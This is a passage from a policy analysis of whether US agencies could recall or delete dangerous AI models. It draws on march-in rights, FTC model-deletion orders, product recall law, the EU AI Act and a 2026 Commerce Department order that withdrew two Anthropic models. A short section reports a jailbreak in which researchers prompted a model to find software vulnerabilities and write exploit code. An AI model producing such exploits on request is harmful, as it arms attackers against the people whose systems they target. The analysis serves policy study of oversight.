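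Ownership of the enzyme model would be at least as mixed as that of a typical drug, with contributions from the original developer, the laboratory and the company. But mixed ownership is mainly a problem for someone who wants to start selling a product. A generic manufacturer needs permission under every patent, so one private patent can block it. Somebody who wants to stop a product needs only one right that it infringes. If the Department of Energy owned a patent that the enzyme model could not run without, or had an enforceable condition in the data licence, the private contributions would not protect the company. The 2 percent figure therefore shows how rarely march-in could lower a drug's price, but it is little evidence of whether other retained rights could support a recall.

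The officials GAO interviewed in 2009 also worried that the existing licensee might know things about making the product that no newcomer knew. This concern applies less to an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights has most of what they need to run and repair it.

### Undisclosed federal funding

Owners of patents that came from federally funded work have to disclose the funding in the patent, but they often add the statement late or leave it out. Ouellette and Sampat found 184 patents on new drugs with some public-sector involvement. Only 139 of those disclosed it in the original text, and another 24 did so in a later correction. The correction for Prozac came 13 years after the filing, and the one for the cancer drug Gleevec came 16 years after. Corrections are available only as page images, so a computer search of patent texts misses them. NIH's own database lacked 64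 patents that carried a statement, and most of those should have been in it.

Officials at all four agencies told GAO in 2009 that they did not look for candidates for march-in and relied on news reports, interest groups and competitors to bring cases to them. They said that any other approach would cost too much. That is believable, since NIH made 50,980 awards to 2,606 institutions in fiscal year 2008, and an invention can take 14 years to become a drug.

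Outsiders cannot see the best evidence, because since 1984 the act has required agencies to keep confidential whatever owners report about how they use a funded invention. Love (2026) wants Congress to restore the original wording, which let agencies decide. His case is strong, since it makes little sense to rely on the public for warnings while keeping the reports from it.

Agencies rarely start march-in cases on their own because records of federal funding are poor, but this does not explain why petitions were refused. In the main petitions, NIH accepted or knew that federal money was involved.

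The problem is probably worse for AI models. A drug at least appears in a public list with its patents. The enzyme company may have no patent, and it doesn't have to mention the grant on the page where it posts the weights. Outside researchers who found the toxin problem might not know to tell the Department of Energy.

### Slow procedure

NIH officials told GAO that march-in would be of limited use in an emergency. The handling of past petitions supports their view, since agencies took months just to decide not to start a proceeding. In 2009, nobody in the NIST office responsible for the rules had any experience with march-in.

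Love (2026) blames the suspension of march-in decisions during appeals, which he says agencies have used as an excuse for not marching in, and proposes abolishing it. That would help if the Commerce Department also changed its regulation, but it would not have changed the outcome of any petition so far, because no agency has reached a decision that an owner could appeal.

Much of the delay was also within the agencies' control. None of the officials GAO interviewed thought the rules burdensome enough to justify writing their own guidance, and some valued the detail because it guaranteed everyone a fair hearing. They said that in an emergency they would use section 1498, which lets the government use any patent immediately and pay later. Slowness is therefore a good reason to choose a different power when one exists. Section 1498 works for a vaccine, but it only lets the government use an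 invention, so an agency that wanted the enzyme model off the internet would have no such alternative.

A slow procedure also does more harm with an AI model than with a drug. Holtkamp and colleagues estimate that each delay reduces, but does not eliminate, what buyers save on a drug. Once people who want a toxin have a model's weights, a later order achieves very little.

### Funder and enforcer

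An agency that marches in has to act against a partner it chose and paid. NIH described this conflict in April 1995, when it gave up a contract clause on drug prices. Its advisory committees had concluded that NIH lacked both the legal mandate and the expertise to regulate prices, and that trying would conflict with its duty to move inventions into industry. Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, said in the announcement that the agency's expertise was "in biomedical research, not in product pricing". According to Kesselheim's slides, Treasure and colleagues found twenty years later that NIH was still ill-equipped to handle a march-in and wary of its effect on commercialisation.

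Officials told the GAO in interviews that they would rather talk to contractors than start formal proceedings against them, which fits this account. The evidence is only suggestive because no one has compared a funding agency's decisions with those of an independent body that had the same power.

Funding agencies can be strict about issues they care about, as the Army was about disclosure and the Department of Energy is about domestic manufacturing in its templates. It is unclear whether the department would be as strict about safety recalls, because each model it withdrew would count against its own Genesis Mission. But it could not easily claim ignorance, as NIH did, because its laboratories employ specialists in chemical and biological threats.

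This reason would weaken any right a funding agency holds, including one written into a contract. An agency could reduce the conflict by letting someone outside the programme decide when a model is dangerous.

### Fear of deterring partners

People on every side of the debate mention the fear that companies would avoid federal research if agencies marched in. In the comments GAO analysed, 29 of the 52 universities warned that they would find it harder to license inventions, and 32 worried about start-ups and small businesses, several because such firms rely on venture capital. Most of the opposing comments in a random sample of 25 made a similar point about investors' expectations.

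These predictions come from people who would be affected, and the few available observations do not strongly support them. In 2009 nobody GAO contacted could name a researcher who had turned down federal money because of march-in. After one call for applications, 60 small businesses telephoned the Department of Energy to ask about the power, and the overwhelming majority still applied after officials explained it. Executives at two biotechnology companies said investors cared far more about whether a product would work and how soon the company could sell it than about march-in.

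These observations are limited evidence of how companies would react if an agency marched in. The callers were already interested in the money, both of the biotechnology companies already held licences to federally funded inventions, and all of them knew that no agency had ever marched in. Companies that tolerate an unused power might react quite differently to its first use. Technology transfer officials told GAO that the reaction would depend on how well the facts supported the decision. That gives any agency a reason to begin with a clear case, and a model that explains how to make a toxin is a clearer case than a drug that costs too much.

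### The reasonable-pricing clause, 1989 to 1995

NIH once ran something close to a test of this fear. The AIDS drug AZT went on sale in 1987 at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year, which angered a public that knew government scientists had worked on it. From 1989, NIH included a clause in its model contracts that the price of a product under an exclusive licence should bear a "reasonable relationship" to the public investment in it and to the public's health needs. The clause applied to exclusive licences and to cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a company and a federal laboratory work on a project together. Under the licence version, no agency could dictate a price.

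NIH dropped the clause on 11 April 1995, saying that the clause had driven companies away without benefiting the public. Its evidence came largely from two public meetings and from its own scientists, some of whom reported that companies would no longer send them research materials even when no contract was involved. According to BioWorld, a trade publication, NIH had never enforced the clause, and industry representatives argued that its mere presence in contracts did harm.

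Opponents of march-in later based their case on a faulty comparison of the number of agreements before and after NIH dropped the clause. NIH signed 42 CRADAs in 1989 and an average of 32 a year over the next six years, then 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997, after the clause was gone. *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (Love, 2021) shows that 121 of the 153 were a second type of agreement, for the transfer of research materials, which NIH introduced in 1996. The table groups Love's annual figures into six-year periods.

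| Fiscal years | Pricing clause | Standard CRADAs per year | Materials CRADAs per year | NIH budget per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | In force until April 1995 | 32 | None | $9.6 billion |
| 1996–2001 | Dropped | 41 | 83 | $15.4 billion |
| 2002–2007 | Dropped | 33 | 42 | $27.5 billion |

Love is right that most of the jump came from the new type of agreement. His suggestion that nothing else changed is less convincing, because standard agreements rose by about a quarter in the six years after NIH dropped the clause. But NIH's budget grew much faster, and the number of agreements then fell back to its earlier level. Using 1989 as the baseline also makes the opponents' case look stronger, since NIH had signed only 20 agreements the year before.

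The materials agreements are harder to interpret. Love regards them as the older material transfer agreements under a new name, which is plausible, but he gives no figures for the older ones. Some of the increase could be companies that had refused to share materials and now agreed to. The clause probably put off some companies, as NIH's scientists said, but the counts show no large or lasting effect. In 2026 Love conceded that any condition will block some collaborations.

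A result from the early 1990s also may not still hold. Kesselheim doubts that it does for drugs, because manufacturers now do less of their own basic research and depend more on publicly funded discoveries, which gives them more reason to accept conditions. The leading AI companies have less reason to accept them, because they pay for most of their own research and could stop giving the government tools and computing credits through the Genesis Mission. A small firm like the enzyme company needs the grant and the laboratory's measurements much more, and would probably accept the conditions.

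Love's answer to the deterrence problem is a standard condition that an agency can waive. H.R. 10094, a bill that Representative Val Hoyle introduced in August 2026, would require reasonable prices for biomedical products developed with federal support, but would let the health secretary grant an exemption after a public hearing and an economic analysis. A recall clause could likewise be a standard term that an agency could waive if it gave its reasons in public. Because the agency could waive the clause in hard cases, those cases would not be a reason to omit it from every agreement.

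### Which reasons apply beyond drug prices

The table separates the reasons that apply only to march-in and drug prices from those that would also weaken a recall term in an AI research contract.

| Reason | Peculiar to drug prices or patents? | Effect on a recall term in an AI contract |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal grounds | Largely; the dispute is about "reasonable terms" | Slight, if the contract names the dangers that allow a recall |
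| Mixed patent ownership | Yes, because a generic drug needs every patent | Slight for the company that signed |
| Undisclosed federal funding | No | Slight for the first model, since the agency holds the contract; serious for fine-tunes that strangers make from it |
| Slow procedure | Partly; march-in has its own rules | Depends on the deadlines in the contract |
| Dual role as funder and enforcer | No | Serious, unless someone else decides |
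| Fear of deterring partners | No | Serious with large AI companies, less so with small ones |

A better contract could deal with most of the legal reasons. It would not make an agency willing to use it.

### The unused power as leverage

Some officials think march-in has worked without any agency using it. Staff at the Defense Department, NASA and NIH told GAO in 2009 that they valued the power as leverage in informal talks, and several stakeholders made the same point for the 2026 study. One NIH official said disputes often resolved themselves once the agency became involved, before anyone mentioned march-in. In the early 1990s, a defence contractor in a patent dispute with another raised the idea of a march-in petition. The Defense Department talked to both and withdrew, and they settled.

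Treasure and colleagues concluded that the march-in power can extract minor concessions and may attract licensees who are more likely to bring a product to market. Kesselheim cites the Abbott and CellPro cases as examples of concessions, and adds that no product has been left "on the shelf". The lack of shelved products is weak evidence for leverage, since companies have their own reasons to sell what they have licensed. Universities also write deadlines into their licences and end a licence when the company falls too far behind. Department of Energy officials told GAO that profit already motivated their contractors, and that a power nobody had ever used added little.

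The department's long dispute shows how hard it is to judge whether a march-in threat worked. Knowledge Ecology International attributes Ventana's licence to a march-in petition. GAO describes what appears to be the same case, a 30-month inquiry into genetic inventions, but says that the parties had only borrowed the march-in procedure and that the department found the existing licence fair. If GAO's account is right, Ventana got its licence after the threat of march-in had ended.

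The clearest case of a successful threat involved section 1498 rather than march-in. During the anthrax scare of 2001, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson considered using section 1498 to buy a generic version of the antibiotic Cipro, and its manufacturer, Bayer, cut the price by nearly half, as Holtkamp and colleagues recount. Thompson could have acted at once, without a hearing, and the government was also the customer, advantages that march-in does not offer. The Commerce Department's letter to Harvard suggests that officials still see march-in as useful pressure, and the law firm Jones Day, in *Unintended Consequences*, advises companies with federally funded inventions, including those in AI, to review their patents for the risk.

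The arguments about leverage and deterrence both assume that companies take an unused power seriously. If the pricing clause frightened companies even though NIH never enforced it, march-in could also frighten them into good behaviour. If the 60 small businesses were right not to worry about the power, it neither deters much nor achieves much. It is therefore hard to maintain, as some defenders of the present system do, both that march-in keeps licensees honest while it lies unused and that nobody minds it.

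A proper test would compare companies that faced the threat of march-in with similar companies that did not. Researchers could take inventions from the same universities, some with federal funding and some without, and see whether their licensing or prices diverged after an event that made march-in more likely, such as the 2023 draft or the Harvard letter. A difference would suggest that the threat had an effect, and its direction would show whether the threat mainly restrained companies or deterred them from licensing federally funded inventions. The study would require licensing records, which are mostly confidential.

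Neither of GAO's studies found a measurement of this kind. In 2009 the agencies and technology transfer organisations didn't even have data on how often march-in came up in negotiations, and in 2026 GAO wrote that it could discuss only hypothetical effects. For AI, the Department of Energy could start collecting the evidence now. For each dangerous flaw reported in a funded model, it could record what it asked the developer to do, whether any payment was still outstanding, and how many days the repair took.

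## Cases where licences were revoked or models deleted

In 2022 a company lost its licence to a battery invention from a Department of Energy laboratory, although the department has never used its march-in rights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has made several companies delete AI models since 2021. In 2025 the English health service halted work on a model that researchers had trained on patients' records. These cases are a biased sample because they include only those in which a model or licence was withdrawn. They can show what makes a withdrawal possible, but not how often authorities with similar powers do nothing.

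### The vanadium battery licence

A vanadium flow battery stores energy in tanks of liquid, which makes it long-lasting and potentially useful for power grids. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state found that adding hydrochloric acid to the liquid raised the battery's capacity and cut its cost. One of them, Gary Yang, founded UniEnergy Technologies in 2012 and licensed the invention. Only three companies could hold such a licence at a time, according to InvestigateWest's *WA battery maker faces accusations it gave U.S.-owned tech to China*. The licence required UniEnergy to manufacture in the United States.

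UniEnergy had trouble paying for materials, and its American pilot projects did badly. In 2016 it granted a sublicence to Dalian Rongke Power, a Chinese manufacturer, as Storrow (2022) recounts in *DOE*. UniEnergy defaulted on a loan in 2020, and the lender sold its assets to Vanadis Power, a Dutch firm that took over the licence. The laboratory approved both deals.

In 2022 reporters from NPR and the Northwest News Network reconstructed this history. The department terminated the licence after NPR sent it written questions with a timeline of events (Michigan Public, 2022). That account names Dalian Rongke as the company that lost its licence, whereas the department's later review names Vanadis. Both may be right, because a sublicence often ends when the licence it depends on does.

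The review, which the department summarised for E&E News that October, found that UniEnergy had failed to meet its obligations for most of its time as a licensee, and that the laboratory had repeatedly granted it "formal and informal relief". Staff turnover and poor records had made the company harder to monitor. The investigators also thought that the laboratory could have refused the transfer to Vanadis, though UniEnergy had used the licence as security for its loan and a refusal might have led to a lawsuit. The laboratory knew who held the licence and had the power to act on years of apparent breaches, but the licence remained in force until reporters asked about it.

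Ending the licence did not stop production in China. Storrow writes that Dalian Rongke had celebrated the installation of the world's largest vanadium flow battery earlier that year. A US patent cannot be enforced in China, and a licensor cannot take back what engineers have learned. The termination created an opening for American firms such as Forever Energy, which had tried to get a licence. The department wanted the battery made in the United States, so this revocation too was about who could supply a product, and nobody had suggested that the battery was unsafe.

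### How the FTC came to order companies to delete models

The FTC does not need a retained right to have a model deleted. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks its own promises about customers' data may violate it. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can negotiate a settlement in which the company gives up what it gained, including any model it trained on the data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

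The FTC makes companies delete models as well as data because a model is a product of its training data, as Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains. A company that deletes only the data keeps much of the benefit. The FTC applied this reasoning in 2019 to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. But its settlements that year with Google, for $170 million, and Facebook, for $5 billion, let both companies keep their algorithms. When the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete its models in 2021, Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the decision an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

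Everalbum ran an app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its face recognition feature, used their photos to develop face recognition technology, and broken its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations.

### What the Everalbum order covers and how the FTC checks it

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* requires Everalbum to delete "Affected Work Product", defined as any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using face images and other biometric information from Ever users. Nobody has to work out how much the photos contributed or which weights came from them. If Everalbum had trained a model mostly on lawfully obtained pictures and added a few thousand of its users' photos, it would have to delete the whole model. The definition would probably also cover a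 later fine-tune of that model, because the photos helped to produce it too.

The definition is broad, but the order binds only Everalbum, its successors, its staff, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. It would not normally bind a customer who had already received a copy and was using it independently. Everalbum does not have to list the people who have copies or ask for the copies back.

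The company had 30 days to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and 90 days to delete the affected models. It had to send the FTC a statement about each deletion, sworn under penalty of perjury. After a year, it had to submit a sworn report on its compliance with the whole order. For the order's 20-year term, the FTC can demand further reports and records within ten days, interview employees who agree to talk, and pose as a customer without warning. Violations can lead to civil penalties.

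The order does not require an outside inspector to search the company's servers or test its later models for traces of the deleted ones. Compliance therefore depends mainly on the company's word and the risk of being caught lying. That is a reasonable check on a business whose executives could face prosecution, but it would not find a copy that an employee had taken home.

Everalbum also gave up its right to challenge the order in court. WW and Rite Aid later agreed to model deletion in settlements too, so these cases do not show whether a court would order a company to delete its models if the company fought the order.

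### WW and Rite Aid

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app for children called Kurbo. The government alleged that the company had collected information from children under 13 without proper parental consent, which violates a separate children's privacy law. In a 2022 settlement, WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms it had built with that data. As with Everalbum, the company had to delete the models because of where the data came from, regardless of how well they worked.

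The Rite Aid case came closer to a complaint about a dangerous model. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used face recognition in some shops to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow, search or accuse innocent customers, and that the errors were more common in mostly Black and Asian areas. The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it also required the company to delete the images and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom".

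Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete their copies, which the Everalbum order did not require. It must stop using any similar biometric system if it cannot control the risks to customers, which is close to a standing duty to withdraw an unsafe system. But this duty binds a retailer that uses the technology, and would not help against a developer that had released a model to the public. The settlement also came three years after Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition.

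### The FTC's change of direction in 2025 and 2026

One FTC order restricted an AI product because of what its users might do with it. Rytr sold a writing tool that could generate consumer reviews. Rytr had posted no reviews itself, but the FTC argued that the tool gave other people the means to deceive shoppers. The company accepted an order that barred it from offering any AI service that could generate reviews. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the case and set the order aside because it no longer considered the order in the public interest, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*.

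The reversal came after President Trump told agencies in January 2025 to review earlier AI actions that conflicted with his aim of strengthening American leadership in AI, as DiResta (2026) explains in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The Rytr decision shows that an order against an AI capability may last only as long as the commissioners support it. It does not show how the FTC would treat the enzyme model, because fake reviews are much less dangerous than toxins.

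The FTC's settlement with the dating site OkCupid in March 2026 was also milder than the earlier ones. In 2014 OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which its founders had invested. It had no formal agreement with Clarifai and set no limits on how the company could use the photos. A New York Times article in 2019 prompted an investigation. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises, but it did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Riverfront Times' *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech* points out that the settlement did not require Clarifai to delete anything. The settlement also did not require a continuing compliance programme, unlike many of the earlier privacy settlements that Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) compares it with.

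On the day the FTC announced this settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that orders to delete data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", Law360 reported. He added that all options remained available.

Clarifai deleted the photos and the models anyway. It certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC eight days after the announcement, and the following week it told the office of Democratic Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted the models too, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Publicity and political attention may therefore be enough to get a model deleted when one company controls it and has little reason to keep it. Face recognition has improved greatly since 2014, so Clarifai may not have given up much. Clarifai said it had not shared the data, but it is not known whether other companies have models derived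 from Clarifai's.

### The Foresight pause

Foresight predicts the likely next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on the records of about 57 million people in England, which covered more than 10 billion events such as diagnoses and hospital admissions. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that they started from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, so Foresight is a derivative model, like the enzyme company's.

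General practitioners (GPs) had supplied some of the records for research on Covid-19. After the researchers publicised the model in May 2025, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known that anyone was using these records to train AI. Their joint committee asked NHS England, which runs the health service, to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. In early June, about a month after the model was publicised, NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer investigated.

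Nobody had established a breach by then. NHS England said that a data-sharing agreement covered the project and that a GP advisory group had reviewed it, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The privacy campaign group medConfidential disputed this in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the regulator. It argued that the advisory group had discussed the agreement in 2020 and 2021, before Foresight began in 2023, and that the group's minutes never mentioned an AI model. If that is right, the group reviewed Covid research, and its review was later treated as approval for a project it had never seen.

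NHS England could stop all work on the model at once by suspending access, without settling the argument, because the model had never left its computers. The researchers worked inside a secure environment, and NHS staff had to check any results before they could take them out. According to the researchers' August 2026 preprint, as quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, they had by then trained several versions of the model and generated predictions, but had not asked to export any results.

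The same article says that the Information Commissioner accepted NHS England's view of Foresight as a Covid project. It also describes a 2026 government direction that allows wider use of the GP records, which may weaken the original objection. But medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the project remains paused and that the researchers have not submitted it for fresh approval. Nothing indicates that NHS England has deleted the model. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still describes it as a way to help clinicians and planners, who are going without that help during the pause if the model works as its developers hope.

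### Why these authorities acted when march-in agencies did not

| Case | Power used | What prompted action | What stopped | Copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanadium battery, 2022 | Licence with a US manufacturing duty | Questions from NPR, six years after the Chinese sublicence | Permission to use the invention | Production in China continued |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Consumer protection law | Misleading users about their photos | Models built with the photos | Outside the order if the holder was independent |
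| WW, 2022 | Children's privacy law | Collecting data without parental consent | Models built with the data | Not known |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Consumer protection law | False matches and weak safeguards | Models built with the images; face recognition for five years | Rite Aid had to ask third parties to delete them |
| Clarifai, 2026 | None against Clarifai | The settlement with OkCupid | Models built with the photos | Not known |
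| Foresight, 2025 | Control of the data and computers | A complaint from GPs' organisations | All work on the model | None known |

A clear breach and a single identifiable holder may matter more than the strength of the legal right, but the evidence supports only part of this explanation.

Having a single holder helps to explain what these authorities achieved when they acted. NHS England controlled every known copy of Foresight and stopped all of them. The laboratory could end a battery company's licence, but by then the knowledge had spread to China. Having a single holder cannot explain why these authorities acted and the march-in agencies did not, because the patent owners in the march-in petitions were just as easy to identify.

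Whether a company had broken an obligation better distinguishes the two groups. When NIH considered the petitions on Norvir and Xtandi, it did not think the companies had broken any, and a march-in would have required another manufacturer to step in. Enforcing an obligation after a breach is simpler, and an owner can delete a model without anyone first finding a replacement.

But a breach did not always lead to revocation or deletion, and a proven breach was not always needed. The laboratory tolerated UniEnergy's breach for years, and Google and Facebook kept their algorithms after paying large sums over privacy violations. In the Foresight case the breach was disputed, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of one.

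The strength of the right also mattered more than the hypothesis allows, if strength includes practical control. NHS England acted fastest and most completely because it ran the computers. The FTC could write detailed orders because it could threaten to sue and seek penalties for later violations. Legal strength on paper mattered less. The manufacturing duty, for example, was ignored for a long time.

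Authorities acted in the battery and OkCupid cases after pressure from reporters, and in the Foresight case after pressure from doctors. This pattern suggests that authorities often need outside pressure to act, but it could also result from how cases become known. A laboratory that ended a licence without press coverage would be unlikely to appear in this collection.

None of these cases began with a model that gave people dangerous capabilities. The nearest equivalent is Rite Aid, whose false matches harmed people because of how that one company used its system. The enzyme company is easy to identify, but thousands of other people have its weights. The laboratory could close the gap between data and weights in the Department of Energy's templates by borrowing the definition from the Everalbum case and requiring a licensee that broke the data terms to delete any model developed even partly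 from the laboratory's measurements. The laboratory would still have no remedy against a company that had kept to every term.

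## Recall powers that rest on regulation, and a contract clause modelled on them

A carmaker has to recall a car with faulty brakes even if it has broken no promise, because its duty depends on the danger. The Department of Energy's templates contain no such duty. Product regulators have decades of experience with such duties, and their results show how much a recall can achieve when the law fully supports it.

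### Vehicles

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires a recall when a vehicle has a safety-related defect or fails to meet a federal safety standard. Once a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has such a problem, it has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and normally another 60 days to write to the owners. The manufacturer must repair the vehicle for free, replace it or refund the price. Dealers may not deliver an affected new vehicle until it is fixed. A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of about $28,000 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

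Recalled cars are fairly easy to find, because each has a unique identification number, manufacturers must keep records of first buyers, and states have records of who has registered a car since. Even so, NHTSA has long estimated that about a quarter of recalled vehicles never get repaired. Older cars have often changed hands several times, and some owners ignore the recall letter.

A software fix avoids much of this trouble. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the repair over the internet. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked, because some of the repaired cars had crashed. Like Tesla, the provider of a closed AI model can reach every copy at once, but somebody still has to check that the fix works.

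NHTSA can also order a recall, but this takes far longer if the manufacturer resists. ARC Automotive, which makes airbag inflators, refused the agency's request for a recall in May 2023. NHTSA published an initial decision covering about 52 million inflators that September, but had not issued a final order more than a year later.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act before hearing from the manufacturer. If it finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The manufacturer can have an informal hearing within ten days, after which the FDA can turn the order into a recall.

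The FDA rarely uses this power, because manufacturers carry out nearly all device recalls themselves. A manufacturer that starts a repair or removal to reduce a health risk must report it within ten working days. It must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days. For some implants and life-supporting devices, the FDA can require the manufacturer to track each unit to a patient and supply that patient's details within ten working days of a request.

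These powers have limits that would matter for AI too. The FDA can't order a recall of devices from individual patients. It can only make the manufacturer warn them. GAO found in a 2011 report on device recalls that companies often failed to correct or remove every unit, even when the risk was the most serious kind. Warnings can also fail. Philips began recalling millions of breathing machines in June 2021 because foam inside them could break down and release particles. Nine months later, the FDA judged the company's efforts to tell patients inadequate and ordered it to notify them again.

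### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a recall power written for AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Four months of enforcement is too short to judge how the Commission will use the recall power.

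The article is looser than the American product laws. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the separate provision on withdrawal and recall sets no condition beyond the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, for which the article sets no time limit, and can make binding any commitments the provider offers there. Before it can fine anyone, it must also follow procedural safeguards, which the act requires it to set out in separate rules.

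The act defines the recall of an AI system as having it returned, taken out of service or disabled, but it does not define recall for a model. The meaning is clear enough for a closed model. For downloaded weights, the Commission could require the provider to take down the files and tell users to stop using them, but the act does not require anyone to keep a list of those users.

Article 93 would probably not cover the enzyme company. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements would use a tiny fraction of that. The act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and many Genesis Mission projects could claim that exemption.

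### State laws

The American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation but cannot order a developer to withdraw a model. The law could still lead to a withdrawal indirectly, because a developer whose framework promised to withdraw a dangerous model would break the law by keeping it online.

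New York came closer when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban, and the law that takes effect in January 2027 relies on published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has added annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits may reveal that a model is dangerous, but they do not remove it from the market.

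### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government used export law to get two AI models withdrawn worldwide in June 2026. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners.

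Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order formally restricted only who could use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone worldwide that night.

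The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis published three days after the order, cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, for the government's side. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that exposed minor, known flaws.

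Anthropic's later tests support its view of the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for other developers to check on their own models.

According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks had written that the administration hoped Anthropic "remediates the safety issue" so that Fable could return to general release. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.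 Fable 5 returned the next day.

The order lasted 18 days. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted it after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The government in effect obtained a temporary withdrawal, a repair and promises about future conduct, although export law gives it no general power to recall unsafe software.

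### Whether export law allowed it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

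Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries. That rule was a poor fit, because the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

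The harder question was whether using a model over the internet exports anything. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model (distillation). The essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as such an export of the source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct that code from the program.

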